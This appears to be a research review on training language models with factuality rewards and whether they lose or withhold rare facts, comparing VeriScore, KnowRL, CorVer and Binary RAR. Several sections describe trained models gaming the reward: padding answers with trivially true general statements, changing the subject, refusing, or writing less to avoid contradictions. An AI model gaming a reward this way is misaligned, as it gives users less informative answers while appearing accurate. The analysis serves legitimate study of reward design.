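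Whether abstaining is a model's best choice depends on how the designer scores it. Under Meta's reward, an answer without claims earns 0 from the first two terms, and any claim with some chance of support earns more. Refusing outright is therefore a poor choice unless the judge rates it highly. Saying that details are scarce probably doesn't lower the reward, because it adds no checkable claim.

The calculation changes for short questions if the reward is +1 for a supported answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an unsupported answer. If *q* is the chance that the checker supports the answer, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.5. A model that is right 90% of the time should answer. But with a coverage of 0.5, the checker supports only half of the correct answers, so *q* is 0.45 and the model earns more by saying that it doesn't know.

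## Do models trained on support-based rewards lose or withhold rare facts?

Suppose that before training, a chatbot could name Ana Brezovar, the invented engineer, as the designer of the footbridge at Podlesk, but after training, its biography of her no longer mentions the bridge. Training may have damaged the knowledge, so that the model gets the designer wrong even when asked directly. Or the model may have retained the knowledge but omit the bridge or write something more general.

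A forced-answer test can distinguish lost knowledge from withheld knowledge, which a reader can't do from the biography alone. Researchers ask the model a direct question, tell it to give its best guess, and compare its accuracy before and after training. If accuracy holds steady while the model declines more questions or volunteers fewer facts, the knowledge is still there.

A small change in the model can hide a fact. Many evaluations use only the model's most probable answer, so if training lowers the probability of the right answer from 55% to 45% and raises that of a vaguer answer from 45% to 55%, the right one disappears from the results. Random sampling doesn't always bring it back. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, that common sampling settings discard the least probable words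 before choosing one, and that the correct word for a rare fact is often among those discarded.

### Meta's results and the Leon Wildes answer

The averages from Meta's run suggest that training did not make the model withhold facts. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. On the biography benchmark, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported facts from 10.3 to 14.8. If the model had just said less about little-known people, it would have produced fewer supported facts. GPT-4o, which judged the answers for helpfulness, preferred the trained model's biographies to the original model's in 59.8% of comparisons.

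But a supported fact can be about anything. In the early answer on Leon Wildes, the model gave one fact about him, said that details were scarce and moved on to immigration law. Under the first term of Meta's reward, *F*/(*T* + 1), that one fact alone scores 0.5. Adding 20 confirmed facts about immigration law raises the score to 21/22, or about 0.95. The formula therefore favors this change of subject when claims about a person are hard to confirm.

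The answer fits the prediction, but coverage gaps may not have caused it. Wildes is better documented than the model's answer suggests. He was the lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation from the United States in the 1970s, which is easy to find with a web search. This is the most important fact missing from the answer, and the checker would probably have supported it, so the reward would have favored including it.

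If the model knew little about Wildes, padding its answer with easy facts would have raised *F*/(*T* + 1) even with a complete source. The untrained model's answer to the same question would help decide between these explanations, as would asking both models who represented Lennon. Chen and colleagues at Meta chose this answer to illustrate a flaw in an early reward, so it doesn't show how often the flaw occurred.

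Their comparison of different rewards is better evidence. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
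| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance judge (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Adding the credit for detail brought 8.3 more supported facts per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported claims. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore supported, compared with about 75% of the claims in answers without the credit. The team looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question, which fits the fall in GPT-4o's preference.

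So a support-based reward without a relevance check did push this model toward general statements. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 per answer to between 10 and 11 under all three rewards in the table, but it is less clear what the general statements replaced, because nobody checked how many of the missing claims were true.

### A second model trained on VeriScore

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of training and also ran a forced-answer test. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with VeriScore as the reward. This was a baseline for their own reward, which penalises only contradicted claims, so they had less reason than Meta's team to get the best out of VeriScore.

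The researchers stored up to ten web pages for each prompt instead of searching the live web during training. They found the pages by searching Google for a reference answer to the prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. For each claim, the judge read the four best-matching passages of up to 256 tokens. The stored pages cover the facts in the reference answer well but cover other facts only by chance, so there were probably coverage gaps whenever the model made a true claim that the reference answer didn't mention. However, the three-page minimum kept the least documented prompts out of training.

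| Qwen3-8B | Before | After VeriScore training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% |
| Score on AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 |
| Wrong answers on PopQA, "I don't know" allowed | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Right answers on PopQA, best guess required | 20.2% | 19.6% |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of answers to everyday requests against a reference model's answers. The 12.5-point drop on this benchmark resembles what happened at Meta when the reward had no relevance judge. Chen, Asai and colleagues say VeriScore encouraged two habits: adding correct but irrelevant information, and writing "high-level, trivially true statements" in place of informative details. The second habit is the clearest form of replacement. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with one pair of answers but don't count how often it happened. AlpacaEval also measures general quality,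 not rare facts.

PopQA is a more direct test, because its short questions cover subjects of very different popularity, many of them little known. Its answer key comes from Wikidata. When the model had to answer, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The team's PopQA scores for the whole question set are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a set of 500 questions. If so, the model got 98 right after training instead of 101. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 16.4% to 15.4%.

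With 500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so the test could miss a modest loss, such as a fall from 20% to 17%. A fall of that size would mean the model had forgotten about one in seven of the answers it knew. The result is still good evidence against a large loss of the facts PopQA covers.

The model withheld answers to at least 37% of the questions (100 − 43.6 − 19.6), assuming it gets no more right when it may decline than when it must guess. The same calculation gives about 9% for the untrained model. The designers wanted much of this withholding, since the share of wrong answers fell by 27.6 points, but the error rate doesn't show how many right answers the model also withheld.

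The extra refusals are also surprising. If this run gave answers without claims a score of zero, as Meta's first two reward terms do, the model should have gained nothing by declining. It may have learned to avoid doubtful claims in long answers and then done the same on short questions, but nobody tested this.

### When the reward pays for refusing

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, built refusals into the reward. KnowRL trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into *M* atomic facts and checks each one against passages from a knowledge base. The support reward is the share that passes:

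$$r_{\text{fact}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j$$

Here *v_j* is 1 if the passages support fact *j* and 0 otherwise, and the reward is 0 if the reasoning contains no facts. The total reward also includes +1 if the model follows the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. A correct final answer adds 2, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1.

Leaving *r*_fact aside, an answer that is right with probability *p* has an average reward of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. This is higher than the +1 for refusing only if *p* is above two thirds, so a model that is 60% sure of an obscure fact gets more reward on average by refusing.

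Coverage gaps can raise this bar for badly documented topics. Suppose the knowledge base supports a share *s* of the reasoning behind an answer, while a refusal comes with no factual reasoning and gets no support reward. Answering then pays if

$$p>\frac{2-s}{3}$$

With *s* = 0.9, the model should answer whenever it is more than 37% sure, but with *s* = 0.3 the threshold rises to 57%, even if everything in its reasoning is true. This difference matters less if the model reasons at length before refusing, because it then receives the support reward whether or not it answers.

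Ren and colleagues found that training increased refusals in a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most models find hard, its wrong answers fell from 78.00% to 57.67% and its refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. It answered five questions correctly both before and after training, so on balance it withheld nothing it knew, though it knew very few of the answers to begin with.

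A second evaluation showed a clearer loss of correct answers. It used ChineseSimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, and averaged the results over five sampled answers to each question. The other model the team trained, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, went from refusing 35.00% of questions to refusing 68.33%. Its wrong answers fell from 57.87% to 28.40%, so its correct answers fell from about 7.1% to 3.3%. Its precision on the questions it answered went from 10.95% to 10.30%, which means the added refusals replaced right and wrong answers at about the same rate, rather than mostly wrong ones.

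KnowRL's knowledge source is mainly English and may lack Chinese pages, but a missing page about a test question can't have directly caused a refusal, because the checker scored only the answers to training questions. KnowRL's ablation, which trained the DeepSeek-based model with parts of the reward switched off, also suggests that the support reward didn't cause the refusals.

| Reward used in training | Refusals on SimpleQA | Refusals on ChineseSimpleQA |
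|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 24.00% | 20.00% |
| Layout and support | 17.33% | 17.33% |
| Layout and correctness | 37.33% | 55.00% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 40.67% | 35.00% |
| All three, refusals get −1 | 20.33% | 8.67% |

The support reward alone made refusals slightly rarer. They became common only when the correctness term rewarded them, and that term compares the final answer with a reference answer, so a gap in the knowledge base can't affect it. Most of the withholding in KnowRL therefore seems to come from the +1 for refusing. With 300 questions per test, a difference of three or four points could be chance, but most of the relevant differences in the table are much larger.

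### A competitor's rerun

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared their method, CorVer, with KnowRL and three others. CorVer rewards sentences according to how often their subject and object appear together in Wikipedia. The researchers retrained the other four methods on the same 6,621 questions as CorVer, then counted how often each model answered correctly without search. An "I don't know" counted as wrong.

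| Model | TriviaQA, before → after KnowRL | Relative fall | PopQA, before → after KnowRL | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.84% → 50.23% | 13% | 18.54% → 15.17% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.67% → 71.14% | 5% | 31.97% → 29.19% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.32% → 44.09% | 16% | 17.73% → 11.35% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.75% → 62.19% | 2% | 21.45% → 18.20% | 15% |

TriviaQA's quiz questions tend to be about better-known things than PopQA's. After KnowRL training, all four models lost a larger share of their correct answers on PopQA than on TriviaQA, and Qwen3-4B lost more than a third of its correct PopQA answers. This pattern is consistent with models losing or withholding rare facts.

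A reward for refusing would also produce the same result with a perfect source. A model is usually less sure about obscure subjects, so more of its correct answers there fall below the two-thirds confidence threshold. Refusals clearly played a large part in the lost points. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps instead of 100, it refused 26,868 of the 40,964 questions across five benchmarks, or 66%. (The table shows the 100-step version, which did better.) The prompt also invited the model to say "I don't know". Without a forced-answer test, we can't tell from the lost points how much the model had forgotten.

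Fan and colleagues acknowledge that KnowRL aims for appropriate refusals, and that a score that gives refusals no credit penalises it for doing what it was designed to do. They also had an interest in their own method doing better. They ran each configuration once and used their own implementation of KnowRL, with different models and training questions from the original study. In KnowRL's favour, they tried training it for longer and kept whichever version scored better.

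Training a model with support checks doesn't have to make it worse at answering questions about little-known subjects. Li and Ng's FSPO, another method in the same comparison, checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence and also rewards correct final answers. After FSPO training, PopQA accuracy rose for all four models, from 18.54% to 22.11% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 31.97% to 36.77% for Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller gains for the two Qwen models.

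FSPO uses an answer key to reward a correct final answer, whatever the evidence contains, so the support check affects only how the model reaches that answer. Meta's reward lacks this protection. Open-ended answers such as biographies have no answer key, so a model trained on them gets credit for facts only from the checker.

### Does alignment tax rare knowledge?

Badhe and colleagues make a broader claim, that training after the initial phase imposes an "alignment tax" on rare knowledge. They are writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on its scores. In their account, the reward model's examples mostly concern common topics. The language model then learns to withhold what it knows about obscure questions by hedging or refusing, because a wrong answer is penalized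 more, or to replace it with generic answers that leave out rare details.

The argument is plausible, but the survey's citations don't establish it. At least four of the seven works cited in the passage are about alignment in general: OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, a study of how human feedback affects generalisation and the diversity of answers, a paper on instruction tuning with GPT-4, and a method for reducing the "alignment tax". That term refers to general abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation, that a model forgets during alignment. None of the four works measures how well a model recalls rare facts before and after training.

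The survey also concerns feedback from human raters, which works differently from rewards based on evidence. A rater who doesn't recognise a fact may still reward it for sounding right, while a claim checker that finds no evidence rejects it. Evidence that training on human feedback degrades a model would therefore not show that training with a checker does too.

### When the test has the same gaps as the reward

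A test that can't confirm undocumented claims records their loss as progress.

Chen and colleagues at Meta warn that training against one verification system may bias a model toward that system's quirks. To limit this, they used Llama-3.3-70B to split and judge claims during training, and the smaller models that come with the original VeriScore for the final scores. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned what one judge accepts. But both judges rely on Google results, so a true claim that Google doesn't turn up fails in both training and testing.

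The biography results could hide a loss of true claims. The original model's 10.3 supported facts at 25.9% precision imply about 40 claims per biography, of which 29.5 had no support. After training, the model made about 31 claims, of which 16.6 had no support. In the reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues, annotators found that 35% of the VeriScore rejections they audited were wrong. If the same share of the original model's unsupported claims were true, it made about 20.6 true claims per biography, and the checker rejected half of them. Whether that total rose or fell after training depends on which unsupported claims training removed.

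| Scenario | Supported | True but unsupported | All true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| Training removed only false claims | 14.8 | 10.3 | 25.1 |
| Training removed true and false claims in proportion | 14.8 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| Training removed the true ones first | 14.8 | 0 | 14.8 |

The last three rows have the same precision, 47.1%, and the same number of supported facts, so Meta's evaluation would give them the same score. Yet in one row the biographies contain 22% more true facts than before, and in another they contain 28% fewer. The extreme cases are unlikely, and the 35% comes from other models, but the published scores don't rule out the middle row. In that case, training would have made the biographies more accurate by removing false claims, and the gain in supported facts would only have offset the loss of other true facts.

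Checking the removed claims by hand would settle this, but Meta's team did no human validation because of the cost. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers, but that doesn't help much either, since it judged helpfulness without looking anything up.

Tests with an answer key, such as PopQA and SimpleQA, avoid part of the problem because they compare each answer with the key, whether or not a search would have confirmed it. This makes the forced-answer result for Qwen3-8B the most informative number in these studies. But the keys contain only documented facts. PopQA's answers are in Wikidata, so a model could forget every fact like the one about Brezovar's footbridge without lowering its score.

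Splitting the results by popularity would help narrow down the cause. Meta reports a single average for its 183 biographies, although the original biography study sorted people by how rarely they are mentioned. Fan and colleagues split their PopQA results by popularity, but only for CorVer. Even if results for a support-based reward were split this way, a larger drop on obscure subjects could come from wrong rejections or from the model learning not to guess where it knows least. None of the training runs described here separates wrong rejections from correct ones, so they can't show how much of the change in what the models say about rare facts comes from gaps in the checker's sources.

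## Do rare facts gain less than popular ones when corpus frequency is rewarded?

CorVer is the only method discussed so far with results broken down by subject popularity. Fan and colleagues designed it to need less computation than methods such as KnowRL, and its reward gives higher scores to well-documented associations. If rewarding documentation drives out rare knowledge, the effect should be easiest to see in CorVer's results. On PopQA, performance improved on rare facts, but less than on popular ones. Six models gained an average of 7 percentage points on the least popular quarter of questions and 12 points on the most popular quarter.

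### Counting instead of checking

A claim checker reads evidence and gives a verdict, but CorVer only counts. For each sentence, a small language model with half a billion parameters extracts a subject, a relation and an object. The program discards the relation, keeps the main words of the subject and object, and counts how often they all occur within a window of 1,000 tokens in a fixed copy of English Wikipedia. That count sets the reward:

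| Co-occurrences | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |
| No usable subject and object | 0 |

The lookup takes milliseconds. Training Qwen3-8B took 1 hour 36 minutes with CorVer and almost 19 hours with KnowRL on the same type of graphics processor.

This reward applies to the tokens of the sentence that earned it, whereas Meta's gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A low reward for a poorly documented sentence therefore does less to discourage the sentences around it.

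The co-occurrence count measures how often a pair appears together in the corpus, which is only loosely related to whether the sentence is true. In one worked example, a model wrote that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in game 5 of the 1975 Stanley Cup finals on May 19. The deciding game was game 6, on May 27. The sentence still earned +0.1 because the extracted pair, "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", co-occurred 16,484 times. The model was penalized for inventing a governor of Pennsylvania, who had a count of zero.

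In another example, the model correctly named the venue of the 1989 college basketball final twice. The sentence saying that "the game" took place there had a count of 542 and received a reward of +0.1. The sentence that named the 1989 championship in full had a count of 10 and received no reward. Every extra word in the query narrows the search, so precise wording tends to receive less reward than vague wording even when both are true.

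Claims about Ana Brezovar, the invented engineer with the four-sentence article, would earn less under this reward than under a claim checker. A checker can support the claim that she was Slovenian with one sentence from her article. But her name would appear only a handful of times in Wikipedia, so CorVer would probably give that claim −0.1. A sentence about the footbridge would get −0.2, and one about the University of Ljubljana would get +0.1.

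### A quarter of the zero-count sentences were true

To test whether co-occurrence counts track correctness, Fan and colleagues annotated 700 sentences by hand, sampling them by count. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with 20 or more. The reward therefore favors correct sentences on average, but it would also give the harshest penalty to correct sentences with a count of zero and the bonus to incorrect ones with a count of 20 or more.

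The milder penalty may be harder to justify. In an earlier version of the paper, the share of correct sentences rises by 17 points at a co-occurrence count of five, by 3 at ten and by 8 at twenty. Subtracting these increases from 81% leaves about 53% for sentences with one to four co-occurrences. If that is still roughly right, CorVer deducts 0.1 for sentences that are slightly more likely to be true than false.

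The sample was stratified by count, so it doesn't show what share of all true sentences the reward penalises. That share depends on how often sentences about a subject have a count of zero. If 10% of the sentences about a famous person have a count of zero and the rest have 20 or more, then at the audit's rates the reward would penalise about 3% of the true ones. If 80% of the sentences about an obscure person have a count of zero, it would penalise 54% of the true ones. This assumes that 24% of zero-count sentences are true for both people, which the audit did not test.

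### Gains by popularity

PopQA records how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page in a month. Fan and colleagues sorted its 14,267 questions by this number, divided them into four groups of about 3,570, and measured each model's accuracy gain in percentage points in each group.

| Model | Least popular quarter | Second | Third | Most popular quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +7.33 | +4.66 | +6.98 | +11.91 |
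| Qwen3-4B | +4.79 | +3.59 | +2.75 | +6.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.54 | +3.37 | +6.70 | +7.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | +7.50 | +4.18 | +4.04 | +8.77 |
| OLMo-2-13B | +8.59 | +7.08 | +13.83 | +19.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.37 | +8.57 | +11.44 | +20.16 |
| **Average** | **+7.02** | **+5.24** | **+7.62** | **+12.34** |

All 24 gains are positive, and every model gained most on the most popular quarter of subjects. But the gains don't rise steadily with popularity. On average they were smallest in the second quarter, and only Llama-3.1-8B gained least on the rarest subjects.

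Percentage-point gains also don't show where each group started. In the earlier version of the paper, which used a somewhat different training setup, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 18.94% to 24.41% on the rarest quarter and from 57.06% to 64.55% on the most popular one. Rare subjects gained less in percentage points, and training corrected a smaller share of their wrong answers, about 7% compared with 17% for popular subjects. But they gained more in relative terms, since the number of correct answers grew by 29% for rare subjects and 13% for popular ones.

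That version compared two predictions. Rare subjects should gain most if CorVer corrects facts that models tend to get wrong, but popular subjects should gain most if it works best where Wikipedia gives it plenty to count. The paper favoured the second explanation and acknowledged that the reward is least informative about rare subjects with little coverage. This weakens one of its arguments for CorVer, which is that checkers built from language models fail on rare subjects because they share the policy's blind spots. Wikipedia counts also have their worst blind spots on rare subjects.

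Page views are an imperfect test because they measure how much people read about a subject, while the reward depends on how much Wikipedia's editors have written about it. An obscure footballer may have few readers but appear in dozens of squad lists. Sorting the questions by how often the subject and the correct answer appear together would be a closer test. Subjects with page views have a Wikipedia page, so even the rarest quarter provides little evidence about people Wikipedia omits.

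Lenient scoring doesn't seem to explain the gains. In the main scores, an answer is correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Without the second criterion, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell by 1.48 points for the untrained Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.31 points for the trained version.

PopQA scores only the final answer, though, while the corpus reward also applies to the explanation. A model could therefore learn to leave rare details out of its explanations without lowering its PopQA score. One experiment in the earlier version suggests that this can happen. CorVer normally counts only the first usable pair in each sentence, so a rare detail later in the sentence isn't penalized. When a variant counted every pair and used the lowest count, Llama-3.2-3B's answers shrank to about a quarter of their former length, and its accuracy on TriviaQA was 57.27% instead of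 62.24%. Fan and colleagues explain that the model avoided low counts by writing less. The reward formulas predict this kind of omission, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the missing details were true.

### Can training on popular facts help rare ones?

CorVer's training questions came from two collections of everyday questions, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. The team removed questions whose subjects it couldn't match to a Wikipedia article. The models therefore rarely trained on a subject with no coverage, and their gains on PopQA's rare subjects must have carried over from training on other questions.

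In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) had already found something similar for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on questions paired with correct answers. In a simulation with artificial facts, fine-tuning on popular facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on obscure ones. With real language models, fine-tuning on the better-known half of the data beat fine-tuning on the other half by 7% on MMLU history questions, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions, another set of questions about subjects of varying popularity.

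In one experiment, every question in both the popular and obscure training sets had one of three answers (the USA, soccer or actor), and the test questions had other answers. Llama-7B scored 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, so the gap can't be explained by the two sets teaching the model different answers. The two versions did about equally well on the best-known test subjects, and the gap widened as the test included less popular ones.

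Ghosal and colleagues think that a model trained on facts it barely knows learns to guess from the type of question. For example, when asked for somebody's occupation, it outputs "actor" and gives less weight to the name. This fits their measurements of the model's attention, which determines how much weight each word gets. Training on obscure subjects reduced attention to the subject's name.

Training on well-known subjects can therefore improve answers about obscure ones, and CorVer's gains on the rarest quarter are consistent with this. But supervised fine-tuning never penalises a correct statement for being rare, so we can't tell from these results whether CorVer's penalty does harm.

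### What the answer reward contributes

CorVer also rewards the final answer. A correct answer gets +2, and a wrong, refused or empty one gets −1. If a training question asks who designed the footbridge at Podlesk, a correct one-sentence answer with a zero corpus count gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, while a wrong answer that names somebody famous gets at most −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. So on questions with an answer key, the corpus reward is far too small for a wrong but common claim to outscore a correct but rare one.

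Unlike KnowRL, CorVer gives the model no reason to refuse, because a refusal earns the same reward as a wrong answer. PopQA also counts a refusal as wrong, so a model can gain points by guessing more often. In the earlier version of the paper, the Qwen3 models refused far less after training, which accounted for part of their gains, while the Llama models refused slightly more.

The two versions of the paper each include ablations, and these disagree on which part of the reward matters more for PopQA.

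| Reward used in training | Llama-3.2-3B (current version) | Llama-3.1-8B (earlier version) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.54% | 28.85% |
| Without the corpus reward | 20.10% | 34.6% |
| Without the answer reward | 21.11% | 31.7% |
| Full CorVer | 26.26% | 35.30% |

For the smaller model, each reward alone added only 2 or 3 points, but together they added almost 8. For the larger model, the answer reward alone produced nearly all of the gain, and the corpus reward added only 0.7 points more. The models, the training setups and the size of the zero-count penalty all differ (the earlier version used −0.3), and each figure comes from a single run. The corpus reward's effect on PopQA could therefore be large, negligible or somewhere in between.

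Neither ablation splits PopQA by popularity. The corpus reward might have helped both popular and rare subjects, or it might have helped popular ones and hurt rare ones while the answer reward lifted both by enough to hide the harm. Running CorVer without the corpus reward and sorting the answers by popularity would settle this for these models, and would take a few hours of training per model.

### Rewarding only the answer key

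An answer key covers every question it was written for, so training with one shows how reinforcement learning affects rare answers when none are rejected for lack of evidence. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way to answer short questions without writing out any reasoning. A larger language model compared each answer with the key and gave it 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The team removed test questions that asked about the same fact as a training question, so that test scores would reflect recall of facts the models already held.

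| Model | PopQA, before → after | SimpleQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.52% → 31.44% | 5.43% → 4.74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21.07% → 27.48% | 3.56% → 4.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.96% → 22.27% | 4.15% → 3.88% |

On PopQA, the models gained 5 to 8 points with no corpus reward. Several of CorVer's overall gains are in the same range, but these models trained on other PopQA questions, which probably made the test easier. On SimpleQA, where the models were almost never right before training, the changes are small enough to be chance.

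To find out which mistakes training corrected, the team took questions from Natural Questions that each original model got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each. Here "rare" means that the model seldom gives the correct answer. Such facts are often, but not always, about obscure subjects. When the correct answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time, compared with about 84% when it appeared in at least 65. When the correct answer never appeared, the trained model still got 6% to 13% of the questions right.

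The trained models could also find in one or two tries answers that the original models needed 16 to 32 tries to find. With 256 tries the difference mostly disappeared, which suggests that training mainly raised the probability of answers the models could already give.

These repair rates would produce larger gains for popular subjects even with a perfect source. Suppose a model gives the right answer about one time in ten on 40% of the popular questions it gets wrong, but on only 10% of the obscure ones, and never gives it in 128 tries on the rest. If training repairs 52% of the first kind of mistake and 10% of the second, it would fix about 27% of the mistakes on popular subjects and 14% of those on obscure ones. CorVer's larger gain on popular subjects therefore isn't evidence that its Wikipedia counts caused the difference.

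### Why rare successes matter

Yang and colleagues also trained models on different parts of the training data. The most useful part was the questions whose correct answer had never appeared in 128 samples. Training on these alone, about 18% of the data, produced about 83% of the gain from the full set. Training on the same number of questions that the model usually got right produced only 31%. Some of the missing answers did appear during training, and each time the reward made them more probable.

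In those runs the model saw each question eight times and gave five answers each time, for 40 tries. If it gives the right answer once in 200 tries on average, it has about an 18% chance of finding it at least once in those 40. At once in 1,000, the chance is about 4%. Training can therefore stall on a benchmark like SimpleQA, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of five equally wrong answers.

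A coverage gap would remove some of these rare successes. More sampling wouldn't help, because a checker without evidence would reject the correct answer every time it appeared. This prediction is untested, because the experiment used an answer key throughout.

One comparison in the study comes close to testing the effect of wrong rejections. The team replaced the judge with a rule that accepted an answer only if it matched the key's wording exactly, so it rejected correct answers phrased differently. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gained 2.0 points instead of the 16.2 it gained with the judge, OLMo-2-7B 1.4 instead of 14.1, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.7 instead of 12.7. The wrong rejections removed most of the improvement, but no model fell below its original accuracy. Because these rejections depended on wording, they may have affected popular and obscure subjects alike. A checker with coverage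 gaps would mainly reject correct answers about obscure subjects, and could reward a well-documented alternative instead.

The original judge also wrongly rejected some answers. The team compared it with human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the annotators considered wrong, but it rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and 5 of the 64 from after. In this sample, accuracy rose by 14 points according to the judge and by 8 according to the annotators. The sample is too small to measure the difference well, but part of the reported gain may come from models learning to phrase answers in a way the judge recognises.

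## What changes if only contradicted claims are penalised?

If a reward falls only when the evidence contradicts an answer, a model isn't penalised for a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia. Chen, Asai and colleagues used this idea in their method, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), and compared it with a baseline in which they trained Qwen3-8B on VeriScore. In their tests, Binary RAR removed more unsupported claims than VeriScore did and left the general quality of the answers almost unchanged. But it also doesn't penalise false claims on matters that no source mentions.

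### One verdict for the whole answer

Binary RAR doesn't split an answer into claims. A keyword search takes the prompt and the answer together and picks the eight best-matching passages, each up to 512 tokens long, from the web pages stored for that prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages alongside the whole answer and looks for contradictions. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the judge finds no contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

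Under the judge's instructions, a wrong date, name or place is an error, and an answer with information that isn't in the documents still gets a 1 as long as nothing conflicts with them. Elsewhere the paper calls an answer correct only if evidence supports all the information in it, but neither the formula nor the instructions require that. The abstract of Chen, Asai and colleagues' 2026 conference version defines the reward by contradictions alone.

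In the example of the hypothetical engineer Ana Brezovar, Meta's reward scored the answer with the true footbridge claim lower than the answer that left the bridge out. Binary RAR gives both answers a 1, and it also gives a 1 to the answer with the made-up opera house. Suppose a fourth sampled answer gets 0 because it gives her birth year as 1921, when her article gives 1911. The original version of GRPO, which this run used, then assigns that answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other three +0.58, so training reinforces the answers with the real footbridge, the made-up opera house and neither building equally.

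The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the same result. If two answers have the same reward, the factor *e*^(*r*/β) cancels and their odds stay what they were before training:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\qquad\text{if } r(y_1)=r(y_2)$$

The 2026 version makes a similar theoretical claim, that the method lowers the probability of answers with errors and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. In practice, an answer counts as error-free if the judge finds nothing in the stored pages that contradicts it.

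In the earlier toy case, a model chose between two equally reliable answers, one that the source covered fully and one that it covered a third of the time. A support-based reward cut the poorly covered answer's share from 50% to 23%. If the source contradicts false versions of each answer at the same rate as it confirms true ones, the expected reward under Binary RAR is 0.9 for the well-covered answer and about 0.97 for the other. With the same β of 0.5, the poorly covered answer's share rises slightly, to 53%.

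### Every claim is a risk

That small rise comes from a general property of the reward. Let *p* again be the probability that a claim is true, and *d* the probability that the judge finds a contradiction if the claim is false. If errors are independent and the judge never sees a contradiction where there is none, adding a claim multiplies the answer's expected reward by

$$1-(1-p)\,d$$

This is never more than 1, so Binary RAR never pays a model for including a fact. At best, a fact is free.

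| Claim | *p* | *d* | Effect on expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's birthplace | 0.9 | 0.8 | −8% |
| The footbridge Brezovar designed | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.5% |
| A guess at another bridge of hers | 0.2 | 0.05 | −4% |

With these illustrative values, a wild guess that few sources could contradict is penalised half as much as a reliable claim about a birthplace. Switching from a support-based reward to this one moves the advantage from claims that are easy to confirm to claims that are hard to contradict.

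The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is that at least one will be contradicted. VeriScore's annotators found that search results contradicted 2.8% of claims. At that rate, 57% of 30-claim answers would contain at least one contradicted claim and receive no reward, compared with 33% of 14-claim answers. A model can therefore raise its average reward substantially by writing less.

The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that discourages brief, uninformative answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its strength to 0.001 in an ablation, the model wrote such answers and did worse on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The main experiments used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the right strength seems to depend on the model.

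### What Qwen3-8B kept and what it dropped

The long-answer figure below is an average over the biography benchmark and WildHallucinations.

| Qwen3-8B | Before | After Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Claims per biography | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Supported claims per biography | 8.8 | 8.6 |
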